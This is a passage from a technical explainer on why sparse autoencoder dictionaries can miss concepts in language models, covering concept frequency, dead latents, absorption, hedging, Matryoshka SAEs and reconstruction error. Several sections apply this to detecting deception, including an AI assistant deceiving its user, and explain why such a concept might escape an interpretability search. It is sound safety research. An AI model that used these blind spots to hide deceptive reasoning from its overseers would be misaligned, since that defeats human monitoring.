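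Other kinds of SAE can also miss weak concepts. In a JumpReLU SAE, each active latent adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss, so the same calculation gives a loss reduction of p(a² − λ), which is positive only when a > √λ. In a TopK SAE, a weak concept can be left out of the K active latents when it occurs alongside many stronger ones.

Even if strength matters this much, frequency alone predicted coverage so well probably in part because frequencies vary far more than strengths. Some words are thousands of times more common than others, while the names of two cities probably contribute similar amounts to the activation. Templeton and colleagues compared concepts within categories such as cities, where differences in strength would matter least. Frequency may predict coverage less well across categories, such as when comparing a city with a mood.

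Existing latents also usually reproduce part of a real concept's vector already, so a new latent can reduce the loss only by reconstructing the rest. If the concept's strength is 12.5 and existing latents cover all but 5 of it, the reduction in loss per occurrence falls from 100 to 6.25, and the concept would have to be 16 times more common to justify a latent. This may partly explain why some boroughs had no latent. If the dictionary has latents for places in London and for residential districts, what remains of a particular borough could be small.

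The formula describes the best outcome, which training may not reach. A latent has to see enough examples of a concept to learn its direction. Templeton and colleagues note that if this takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. If a latent needed 1,000 examples, a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would require 100 billion tokens of text. They think their dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude short of covering all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the methods they used, finding the rest would take much more computation than training the model.

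### Why latents die

A dictionary's nominal width can be misleading because the rule depends on the number of alive latents. The third of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries is eight times as wide as the second but has only about four times as many alive latents.

Latents die because ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. If a latent's value before ReLU is negative on a token, small changes to its encoder weights or bias leave its activation at zero, so they don't affect the loss on that token. Training works by making small changes that lower the loss, so a latent that is negative on every token stops learning. This can happen at the start of training if the latent's random direction matches nothing in the data, or later if the L1 penalty pushes a weak latent towards zero or a large update lowers its bias too far. A TopK latent that never ranks among the K strongest gets stuck in the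 same way.

Researchers have found ways to keep more latents alive. Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead latents, pointing them at activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. In their TopK dictionaries, Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, so that the latent would respond to activations in that direction from the start. They also added a second loss term that trained the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without such measures, but only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained with them.

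That leaves about 15 million alive latents, more than Templeton and colleagues got from a dictionary twice as wide, though the comparison is rough because the two teams studied different models. At a dead share of 7%, the concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would need a width of about 108 million instead of 286 million. A lower dead share reduces the width needed, but the rule still requires the same number of alive latents.

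Some of the additional latents in larger dictionaries represent finer versions of concepts that the smallest one already had. For example, the "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest. Others represent concepts that the smallest one lacked, such as a group of earthquake latents that Templeton and colleagues found only in the two larger dictionaries.

Latents for rare concepts can also be missed because a latent counts as dead if it doesn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. A perfect latent that fires on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of not firing on that sample, so researchers would usually count it as dead and not label it. Even a latent for a concept at the largest dictionary's threshold, once in 12 million tokens, would have about a 43% chance of not firing. That dictionary could therefore have more than 12 million usable latents.

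### The text used to train the SAE

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like the text that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3 Sonnet. Concepts that were rare in the SAEs' training data were therefore rare in the model's too, and the study can't separate the two effects. A missing latent for a rare element is weak evidence about the model if it is missing because the model barely learned about the element, but it is no evidence about the model if it is missing because the element seldom appeared in the SAE's training data.

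A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only the SAE's training text. Kissane and colleagues (2024) did this with Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, in the interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They looked for refusal, the tendency to turn down harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had already found a direction in activation space that controls refusal in chat models, so Kissane and colleagues knew what a good dictionary should contain.

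Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few latents with clear meanings. The latent most closely related to refusal was coarse, and adding its direction to the activations steered the model less effectively than adding the refusal direction itself. They then trained another SAE on the same model's activations, using chat text. It reconstructed the refusal direction better, and its refusal latents steered the model better. Anyone who searched only the first dictionary might have wrongly concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

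Web text is sometimes adequate. Templeton and colleagues' training data included no images and no conversations in the format that Claude uses, but many latents responded to both. One latent, which responds to dialogue and assistants in ordinary text, was active across a wide range of chat prompts. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person. Web text includes plenty of interviews and scripts, which may be enough to learn a latent for dialogue, but it probably includes far fewer examples of a chatbot declining to help.

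Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested what happens when an SAE's training data contains no examples of a concept in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). They used DINOv3, a model that turns images into vectors, and photographs in ten classes, including tench, a freshwater fish. They trained SAEs with and without the tench photographs and measured how well the latents could pick out tench using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

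A single latent in a TopK SAE detected tench with an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench. Without tench in the training data, the best combination of latents still reached 0.80, counting a picture as tench only if every latent in the combination fired. In ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Without tench in training, 94% of the pictures the ReLU combination selected were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench pictures. The results for the other nine classes hardly changed.

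A combination of latents learned for other things can partly cover a concept that was absent from a dictionary's training data, but a person searching for the concept might still fail to find it. Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench photographs to choose the combinations. Someone reading descriptions of individual latents would have no reason to combine those particular ones, and even with the right combination, they would miss about two in five cases.

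The experiment may also make partial coverage look easier than it usually is, because tench was the class that a linear classifier could separate most easily from the rest. The experiment used only ten classes of photographs, which is quite different from searching for one concept among millions in a language model.

### Training an SAE for a rare concept

If the SAE's training text determines which concepts get latents, a researcher can train the SAE on text in which the concept is more common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) do this in *Decoding Dark Matter* and call the result a specialised SAE. They start with an ordinary SAE and a small set of examples from the subject of interest. They use the examples to retrieve similar passages from a large general corpus, then continue training the SAE on those passages.

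In one experiment, researchers started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B and used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text. To measure which words a dictionary covered, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most and checked how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE specialised on the retrieved text covered many more of the rare tokens than an SAE that had continued training on general web text, and many of these were physics terms. This measure is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without responding to the concept behind it.

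A second experiment tested whether the additional latents were useful. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. They then removed latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on men and women in both jobs. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised SAEs, which were trained on text retrieved using five example biographies. When they also retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the gap nearly disappeared (89.0% against 89.5%), so retraining made up for most of what the general SAEs had missed.

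They also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a rare concept contributes little to an average. Their tilted loss for a batch of N tokens with losses L₁ to L_N is

(1/t) log((e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N),

where t sets how much the worst cases count. Take four tokens, three with a loss of 1 and one, containing a rare concept, with a loss of 9. The average is 3. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 7.6, and the rare token has over 99% of the influence on the next training step. As t grows, the tilted loss approaches the largest single loss.

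On a small model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss gave lower maximum errors on rare tokens and a slightly higher average error. In the physics experiment, it further increased coverage of rare tokens. Muhamed and colleagues found that it tends to produce broader latents, which are better for detecting concepts and worse for controlling them precisely. The tilted loss also takes more computation and can be numerically unstable.

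Training on specialised text can make a concept common enough to get a latent, but a small dictionary may need a very large increase in frequency. If the frequency rule holds for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, all alive, a concept needs to occur about once in 16,000 tokens. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens of general text would have to be about 6,000 times more common in the retrieved text. That may be possible for a subject with its own vocabulary, like physics. A very narrow selection may also have drawbacks. In the discussion of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one participant guessed that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for ever narrower combinations of them.

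The method also depends on the researcher's starting examples. Muhamed and colleagues warn that unrepresentative examples can produce a dictionary that misses the relevant concepts. They suggest detecting deception as a possible use, but someone who started with stories about liars would probably retrieve more of the same. The SAE might then learn a detailed set of latents for lying in fiction but none for an AI system that misleads its user.

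### Applying the rule to deception

A researcher who finds no deception latent needs to know how often deception occurs in the SAE's training text before using the frequency rule to judge whether the dictionary should have had one. For an element or a city, they can count a word. But the word "deception" occurs in reviews of spy films and in legal definitions, where nobody is deceiving anyone, and is missing from most actual lies. A lie about having sold a car, for example, may contain no word that a text search could use.

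The count also depends on what the researcher means by deception. They could count every token in a passage that involves a lie, only the tokens of the false statement, or only the point at which the reader can tell it is false. They must also decide whether bluffing in poker, advertising and white lies count. The rule applies separately to each narrower concept, and some of these have latents. Templeton and colleagues found one for treacherous turns, where someone betrays others after gaining an advantage, and another for people who bide their time and hide their strength.

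The concept that matters most for AI safety is probably even narrower, namely that the model itself is deceiving the person it is talking to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 of web text belongs to a passage about deception of some kind, and one in a billion to a passage where an AI assistant deceives its user. Both concepts could reasonably be called "deception", but the rule predicts that the dictionary, with 12 million alive latents, almost certainly has a latent for the first and is about 80 times too small for the second.

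Even a text search that counted a concept accurately could not measure its strength a. A model might represent its own deception only weakly at the layer the SAE is trained on. If the strength there were below λ/2, the concept would get no latent of its own, even if it occurred on every page of the training text.

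## How can a concept be split among latents or hidden inside them?

Even a common, strong concept may not get a latent of its own. Training rewards a dictionary for rebuilding each activation from few latents, and the latents that do this most efficiently often don't match the concepts people have words for. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can go wrong: splitting, absorption and composition. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a fourth, in which one latent blends concepts that tend to occur together.

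| Problem | What the dictionary contains | What a searcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | several narrow latents that together cover the concept, and no general one | many partial matches, each missing most cases |
| Absorption | a general latent, plus narrow ones that replace it on some cases | a latent that looks right but is silent on some clear examples |
| Composition | latents for combinations, such as "red triangle", and none for "red" | latents that fire only when a second property is also present |
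| Hedging | a latent whose direction mixes the concept with its usual companions | a latent that roughly fits but also carries something else |

### Splitting

In splitting, one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, Templeton and colleagues' San Francisco latent became two and then eleven as the dictionaries grew. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in width, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts.

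A search for San Francisco would probably still succeed, because anyone who found one of the eleven latents would recognise the subject. Splitting does more harm when the descriptions of the narrow latents don't name the broad concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The model may well use the general concept of punctuation, but the dictionary contains it only as a shared component of the narrow latents' directions.

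Splitting also lowers the scores of single latents. Suppose each of eleven latents fires on a different eleventh of the positive texts and never on the negative ones. Each latent then has an AUROC of only about 0.55, even though together they would separate the texts perfectly.

### Why a general latent goes silent

Absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary has a latent for the general concept, and that latent works most of the time. For example, deception is a general concept and phishing emails are a specific case of it. Suppose the activation is g on ordinary deception and g + s on a phishing email, where g and s are perpendicular unit vectors.

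A dictionary with one latent along g and another along s rebuilds the phishing activation exactly, with both latents firing at 1. The L1 penalty counts the sum, which is 2. But the dictionary could instead point the phishing latent along (g + s)/√2, which also has length one. Firing alone at √2, this latent gives

√2 × (g + s)/√2 = g + s.

The reconstruction is just as exact, and the activations now sum to about 1.41. The general latent must be inactive on phishing emails, or the reconstruction would contain g twice. The encoder can easily do this by computing g·x − s·x for the general latent, which gives 1 on ordinary deception and 0 on phishing.

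Training can reach this solution by small steps. Suppose the phishing latent takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, so that it points along s + δg. It then fires at √(1 + δ²), the general latent makes up the rest by firing at 1 − δ, and the sum is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Because it keeps falling as δ increases, the drift does not stop partway. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which first described absorption, proves a similar result for latents whose directions may have any length, where the sum falls from 2 to 1. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging still helps because it frees one of the K places for another latent.

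If every kind of deception had its own latent, the general deception latent would never fire, and the concept would be fully split. In absorption, only some kinds have their own latents, and the general one still fires on the rest. Someone who tests such a dictionary with a phishing email might see the phishing and email latents fire but not the general deception latent, although it is in the dictionary.

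Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the latent for the general feature didn't fire on the specific cases, as in the derivation. Absorption can also be partial. In one variation, the strength of the general feature varied slightly, and its latent fired at 1.00 when the feature was present alone and at 0.22 when the specific feature accompanied it at the same strength. When the general feature was a little weaker, at 0.75, the latent didn't fire at all. In another variation, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at only 0.67 when both were present. One concept can therefore weaken the latent for another even when the two don't form a strict hierarchy.

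*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for the reverse case, in which specific concepts disappear into a latent for the general one. Suppose k specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present together, and each adds a part of length α that the general fruit direction doesn't cover. If every active latent adds λ to the loss, the total is λ + kα² with only the fruit latent and kλ with k specific latents. The fruit latent alone gives the lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), the threshold *HiPACE* gives. With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. If λ is above that, a search for bananas would find only a latent for fruit.

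### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption with spelling, where it is clear which words belong to the concept. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. Then, in the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for this model, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction.

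One of these, in a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, seemed to track words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

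To check whether the model used that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured the model's score for S minus its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed only the part of the "short" latent's direction that lay along the probe and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, so this latent had been carrying the information that the word starts with S.

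To turn this test into a rate, they found the words for each letter that the probe got right but on which none of that letter's latents were active. They counted a word as absorbed if another latent had the largest effect by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe got right.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other models. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, varied a lot from letter to letter, and showed no clear pattern across layers. They think their measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. They also measured it only through layer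 17 of 26, because the model moves first-letter information to a later token around layer 18.

L0 affected the main latents too. At a low L0, they rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, and at a high L0 the reverse was true. Latents for rare letters like Z balanced these errors best at the lowest L0, and others did so at an L0 of around 30 to 50. A dictionary tuned for one concept may therefore be badly tuned for another.

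### How SAEBench measures absorption

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the test as one of eight benchmarks, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs. Their version works at every layer and also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. Chanin and colleagues explain how a measure can do this without setting any latent to zero. The researcher measures how far the activation lies along the probe's direction and how much of that distance each latent supplies. If the activation for an S-word lies 10 units along the "starts with S" direction, and the main latent supplies 2 units while other latents supply 8, the others have absorbed 80% of the concept on that word.

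A researcher can also count only the clearest cases this way. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the main latents to be essentially at zero and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the distance. It also extends the test from letters to families of concepts. This is useful because spelling is an unusual subject. Every word has a first letter, so the general concept is always present alongside something more specific.

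Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened as they widened dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents in six of the seven types of SAE they tested. In the seventh, the Matryoshka SAE, it worsened only slightly. Absorption was lower at higher L0.

Reconstruction scores don't reveal absorption, because it leaves the reconstruction exact. More generally, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) note in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an aggregate score can be 0.99 even when 5% of latents behave wrongly, if the others compensate.

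### Composition

Composition lowers the L1 norm of the activations, as absorption does, but it doesn't need one concept to imply another. For example, "red" and "triangle" are independent. If a model represents them along perpendicular directions, the L1 norm for a red triangle is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a single latent for red triangles.

Composition, where one latent represents a combination of concepts, lets fewer latents fire but requires a wider dictionary. To represent ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs either 20 separate latents, two of which fire on each coloured shape, or 100 combined latents, one of which fires. Wider dictionaries have more room for combinations, which is one reason Bussmann and colleagues expect composition to get worse with scale. They look for it by measuring how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's, since the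 directions for "red triangle" and "red square" share a component. Others have decomposed latents by training a second, smaller SAE on their directions.

Deception seems prone to composition because it always happens in some setting. A dictionary might have latents for lying to the police, cheating at cards and hiding an affair but none for deception in general. Someone who searched with only stories about poker would find the card latent and might reasonably mistake it for a gambling latent.

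### Hedging and a wrongly set L0

Splitting, absorption and composition all come from having latents to spare, but hedging happens when a dictionary has too few. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one latent, which fires whenever feature f₁ is present. A second feature, f₂, accompanies f₁ 20% of the time and never occurs alone. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. If the latent points purely along f₁, it misses f₂ on 20% of the tokens where it fires, for an average squared error of 0.2. If it writes f₁ plus a fraction h of f₂, the error is

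0.2(1 − h)² + 0.8h².

This is smallest at h = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. So the latent does best by always adding a little of f₂, even though f₂ is usually absent.

*Feature Hedging* reports experiments on artificial data much like this case. In one, f₂ was present 20% of the time when f₁ was present and 10% of the time when f₁ was absent. An SAE too narrow for both features mixed them when the L1 coefficient was 0.001 but learned the correct direction when it was 0.1. An SAE with enough latents for all the features learned the true ones despite the correlation. The narrow case seems more realistic, since real dictionaries are probably far too narrow to have a latent for every feature. However, an experiment with two features gives little indication of how much mixing to expect in a language model.

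Choosing the wrong L0 can also mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) is about this problem, and its full title includes the claim that incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. A small example shows one way it can happen. A TopK dictionary has two latents, and the model has two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions and strength 1. Only A is present on 40% of tokens, only B on another 40%, and both on the remaining 20%. With K = 2, latents along A and B reconstruct everything exactly. With K = 1, the same latents leave an error of 1 whenever both features are present, so the average error is 0.2.

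The dictionary can do better by tilting each latent towards the other feature. If both tilt by an angle θ, the average error is

0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ).

This is smallest, about 0.15, at a tilt of about 13 degrees. The latent for A then points along (0.97, 0.23) and always adds some of B. The model's features haven't changed, and the latents are wrong only because the researcher set K too low. A third latent could represent "A and B together", which would be composition.

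Both problems make a latent look less relevant to a search than it is. Its top texts contain two subjects, and a language model may label it with the wrong one. Deception tends to appear in text with dialogue, money and conflict, so a latent that mixes deception with one of these could easily get a label that doesn't mention deception.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of five nested groups of latents: the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and the whole dictionary. Each smaller group has to reconstruct every activation using only its own latents.

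The phishing example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the deception latent is in the first group and the phishing latent is in the last. On a phishing email, the first group's squared error is 2 if the deception latent is silent, because the group misses both g and s, and 1 if the deception latent fires. Training therefore favors keeping the deception latent on, and since that latent already supplies g, the phishing latent needs to supply only s.

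Bussmann and colleagues compared their dictionaries with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens so that the number can vary from one token to the next. At an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

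In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent still fired on all the female words, including those names. Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train than ordinary ones.

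Karvonen and colleagues confirmed the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and several other measures, mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200. Above 200, they were often no better than the alternatives. On the much smaller model Pythia-160M, their advantage in separating correlated concepts, such as gender and profession, disappeared.

The design probably protects some concepts better than others, because a general latent benefits only if it belongs to a smaller group than the specific latents that could absorb it. If Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule applies, the first 2,048 latents go to concepts that occur at least once every 2,000 tokens or so. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would first get a latent in the third group, where other latents of similar frequency could still absorb part of it. The inner groups are also narrow by design, and *Feature Hedging* found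 mixing under that condition.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that latents in Matryoshka dictionaries can still be redundant or composite, and vary between training runs. The method trains such a dictionary, estimates how much each latent in the innermost group affects the model's next-word predictions, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. It then trains a new dictionary around that set. After seven rounds with a width of about 65,000, the last two selections shared 197 latents. Dictionaries built around these did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures. But the method selects latents for their effect on prediction across general text, so it would tend to leave out a rare concept that matters in only a few situations.

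Several other remedies appeared in 2026. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and reports consistently less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to ordinary losses, which measure sparsity one token at a time. It adds a loss term that encourages the SAE to use the same latents for similar activations, and reports less of both problems with no drop in reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that SAEs need to learn hierarchies of latents to represent concepts correctly at both general and specific levels. The methods' own developers reported these improvements, and the standard absorption test covers only the first letters of words. It is unknown whether any of these methods would prevent a latent for deception from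 being split or absorbed.

### Adding an adjective

The latents that fire on a word can change a lot with its context, even when no more specific concept takes over. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stand for properties, the word "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel" should activate the same latents as in "This is a shovel", plus some for yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and comparing the latents active on the noun itself.

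Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents switched off. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The pattern was broadly the same across models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But in small artificial models, wide enough SAEs behaved as the simple idea predicts.

Absorption could explain some of the loss, since "yellow shovel" is more specific than "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, which greatly reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between overlapping directions can't explain an effect this large. They traced some of the missing latents by applying the same SAE to earlier layers. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. About 80% of these were now close to their threshold on the noun and few were strongly negative,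 so the signal had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

The model may have represented the noun differently once it had an adjective, in which case the latents reflected a real change. Bolik and colleagues leave open how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the SAE. They tested only adjectives, not paraphrases or changes of topic. Still, a latent found for lies may not fire on "a small, harmless lie", and a searcher may miss a latent that fires on "a lie" if all the test sentences are more elaborate.

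### Searching over groups of latents

A researcher can look for a group of latents that together track a concept, for example with a k-sparse probe. This works well when a concept is split among latents. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". The probe's F1 rose by about 0.08 when it used two latents instead of one, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They treat a rise of more than 0.03 as a sign of splitting.

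A group of latents can recover a composed concept in the same way, but only for the combinations in the labelled examples. With ten shapes, "red" is split across ten latents, and you will find only two of them if the examples contain only triangles and squares. Varied examples also help with the instability that Bolik and colleagues found, because the group can then include both latents that fire on the plain noun and latents that fire on longer phrases.

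This method mostly fails when there is absorption. Suppose the main latent for S fires on 80% of S-words, and 200 latents for single words each cover another 0.1%. A probe with 16 latents would reach 81.5%, and covering every S-word would take all 201. Each single-word latent improves the probe so little that the selection could easily pick a latent that matches by accident instead. Chanin and colleagues therefore had to look separately at the words that the group of latents missed.

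They could do so only because they had a dense probe to identify those words. The absorbing latents are hard to pick out by direction alone, since most had a cosine similarity between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so if the directions were random, more than 100 of the latents in a dictionary of 16,000 would reach 0.05.

Hedging is even worse for a group search. When a latent mixes deception with dialogue because the dictionary has no separate latent for either, adding more latents to the group doesn't help the probe tell the two apart.

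## What does the dictionary leave out of its reconstruction?

An SAE splits each activation into two parts,

x = x̂ + e,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and e is the reconstruction error. All the searches described so far look only at latents. If a concept affects e but not z, none of them can detect it, and neither can a classifier that uses every latent in the dictionary.

The French lease shows how this happens. Its activation was (2.0, 0.4), with the 0.4 along the legal direction, and only the French latent fired, at 1.5. A French text with no legal content might have the activation (2.0, 0). The French latent again fires at 1.5 and the other three stay at zero, so z is identical for the two texts. The error is (0.5, 0.4) for the lease and (0.5, 0) for the other text. A dense probe on x could tell them apart, but nothing computed from z could.

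The loss is rarely this complete in a real dictionary. The French latent's encoder weights probably wouldn't be exactly perpendicular to the legal direction, so legal content would slightly raise or lower its activation. A classifier trained on many latents and many labelled examples might detect these small changes, but a person reading descriptions of the latents would not.

The reconstruction error is large enough to contain many missing concepts. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, it accounted for up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations, and a single concept may need only a tiny fraction of that.

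### Predicting the error from the activation

Researchers often call the unexplained part of the activations the "dark matter" of SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah uses the phrase differently, for features so rare that dictionaries may never pick them up, such as ones for individual coffee shops in San Francisco. Those features would also end up in the error, but only on the few tokens where they occur.

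In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the reconstruction error e a linear map could predict from the activation x, using 329 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a concept along the unit vector g, and g is perpendicular to everything else. The concept's whole contribution, (x·g)g, then goes into the error on every token. This is x multiplied by a fixed matrix, so a linear map can predict it exactly. When a concept does have a latent, the latent may fire too weakly on one token and fail to fire on the next, depending on thresholds, and no fixed matrix can reproduce these errors.

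The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. It predicted less in wider dictionaries and in those with a higher L0. The map did more than scale down the activation x, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x. Scaling alone could have predicted some of the error, since the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations.

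Engels and colleagues then compared dictionaries of different widths with about the same L0. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, though they had fewer dictionaries to compare there.

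If this pattern continues, a wider dictionary can remove only some of the error. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal, so widening it would remove at most about half of the error. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain as well. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A researcher whose examples of deception have unusually large errors in a small dictionary shouldn't expect a larger one to fix this.

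It is less clear what the nonlinear error contains. Engels and colleagues think it consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces, and that features without latents are mostly in the linearly predictable part. To test this, they built artificial activations from known latents and added noise either to the activation or to the SAE's output. As they expected, noise in the output appeared mostly as nonlinear error, and noise in the activation mostly as linearly predictable error. The method did not work as expected when they built the activations from random directions instead.

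They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on linear error explained about 46% of its variance, compared with 41% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. Since an SAE can explain 41% of the nonlinear error with latents only slightly harder to interpret, these results give little reason to rule out hidden concepts there.

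The model uses information in both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error. When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, its next-token predictions got worse. Adding back either part of the error improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### What a dictionary does to a circle

A concept can also be hard to find because the model represents it with more than one direction, as with the circle of weekdays. The original evidence for that circle is in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

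They don't count a concept that takes up several dimensions as a multi-dimensional feature if it is reducible, meaning that some choice of axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, are independent parts, while dog breeds, with one direction for each, are parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way, because whichever axes are chosen, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

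Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero, with Monday at (1, 0). Latent activations can't be negative, so a dictionary that covers the plane with horizontal and vertical directions needs four latents, one for each way along each axis. Tuesday is about 51 degrees from Monday, at about (0.62, 0.78), so two latents fire and their activations sum to 1.40. The average sum over the seven days is about 1.27.

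A dictionary with one latent pointing at each day also reconstructs all seven exactly, but only one latent fires at a time, and their activations always sum to 1. Sparsity therefore favors seven separate latents, as long as the dictionary has room for them. The encoder can separate them because Tuesday's activation has a projection of only 0.62 onto Monday's direction, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 makes the Monday latent fire only on Mondays.

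A search for "Tuesday" would succeed in this dictionary, but a search for "day of the week" would find seven latents that each detect a seventh of the cases, unless the days also share a component outside the circle's plane that a general latent could represent. The list of latents doesn't show that the model has arranged the days in order. Engels and colleagues recovered this order by grouping latents with similar directions, switching off all the others and plotting what remained of the reconstruction.

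The number of latents grows further if the circle is continuous, as it might be for hue. If m latents are evenly spaced and only one fires at a time, the hue farthest from any latent is 180/m degrees from the nearest one, and its squared error is sin²(180°/m). This error is 0.19 with 7 latents, 0.05 with 14 and 0.01 with 28. Each doubling cuts the worst error to about a quarter, so a wider dictionary can keep splitting the same circle into shorter arcs.

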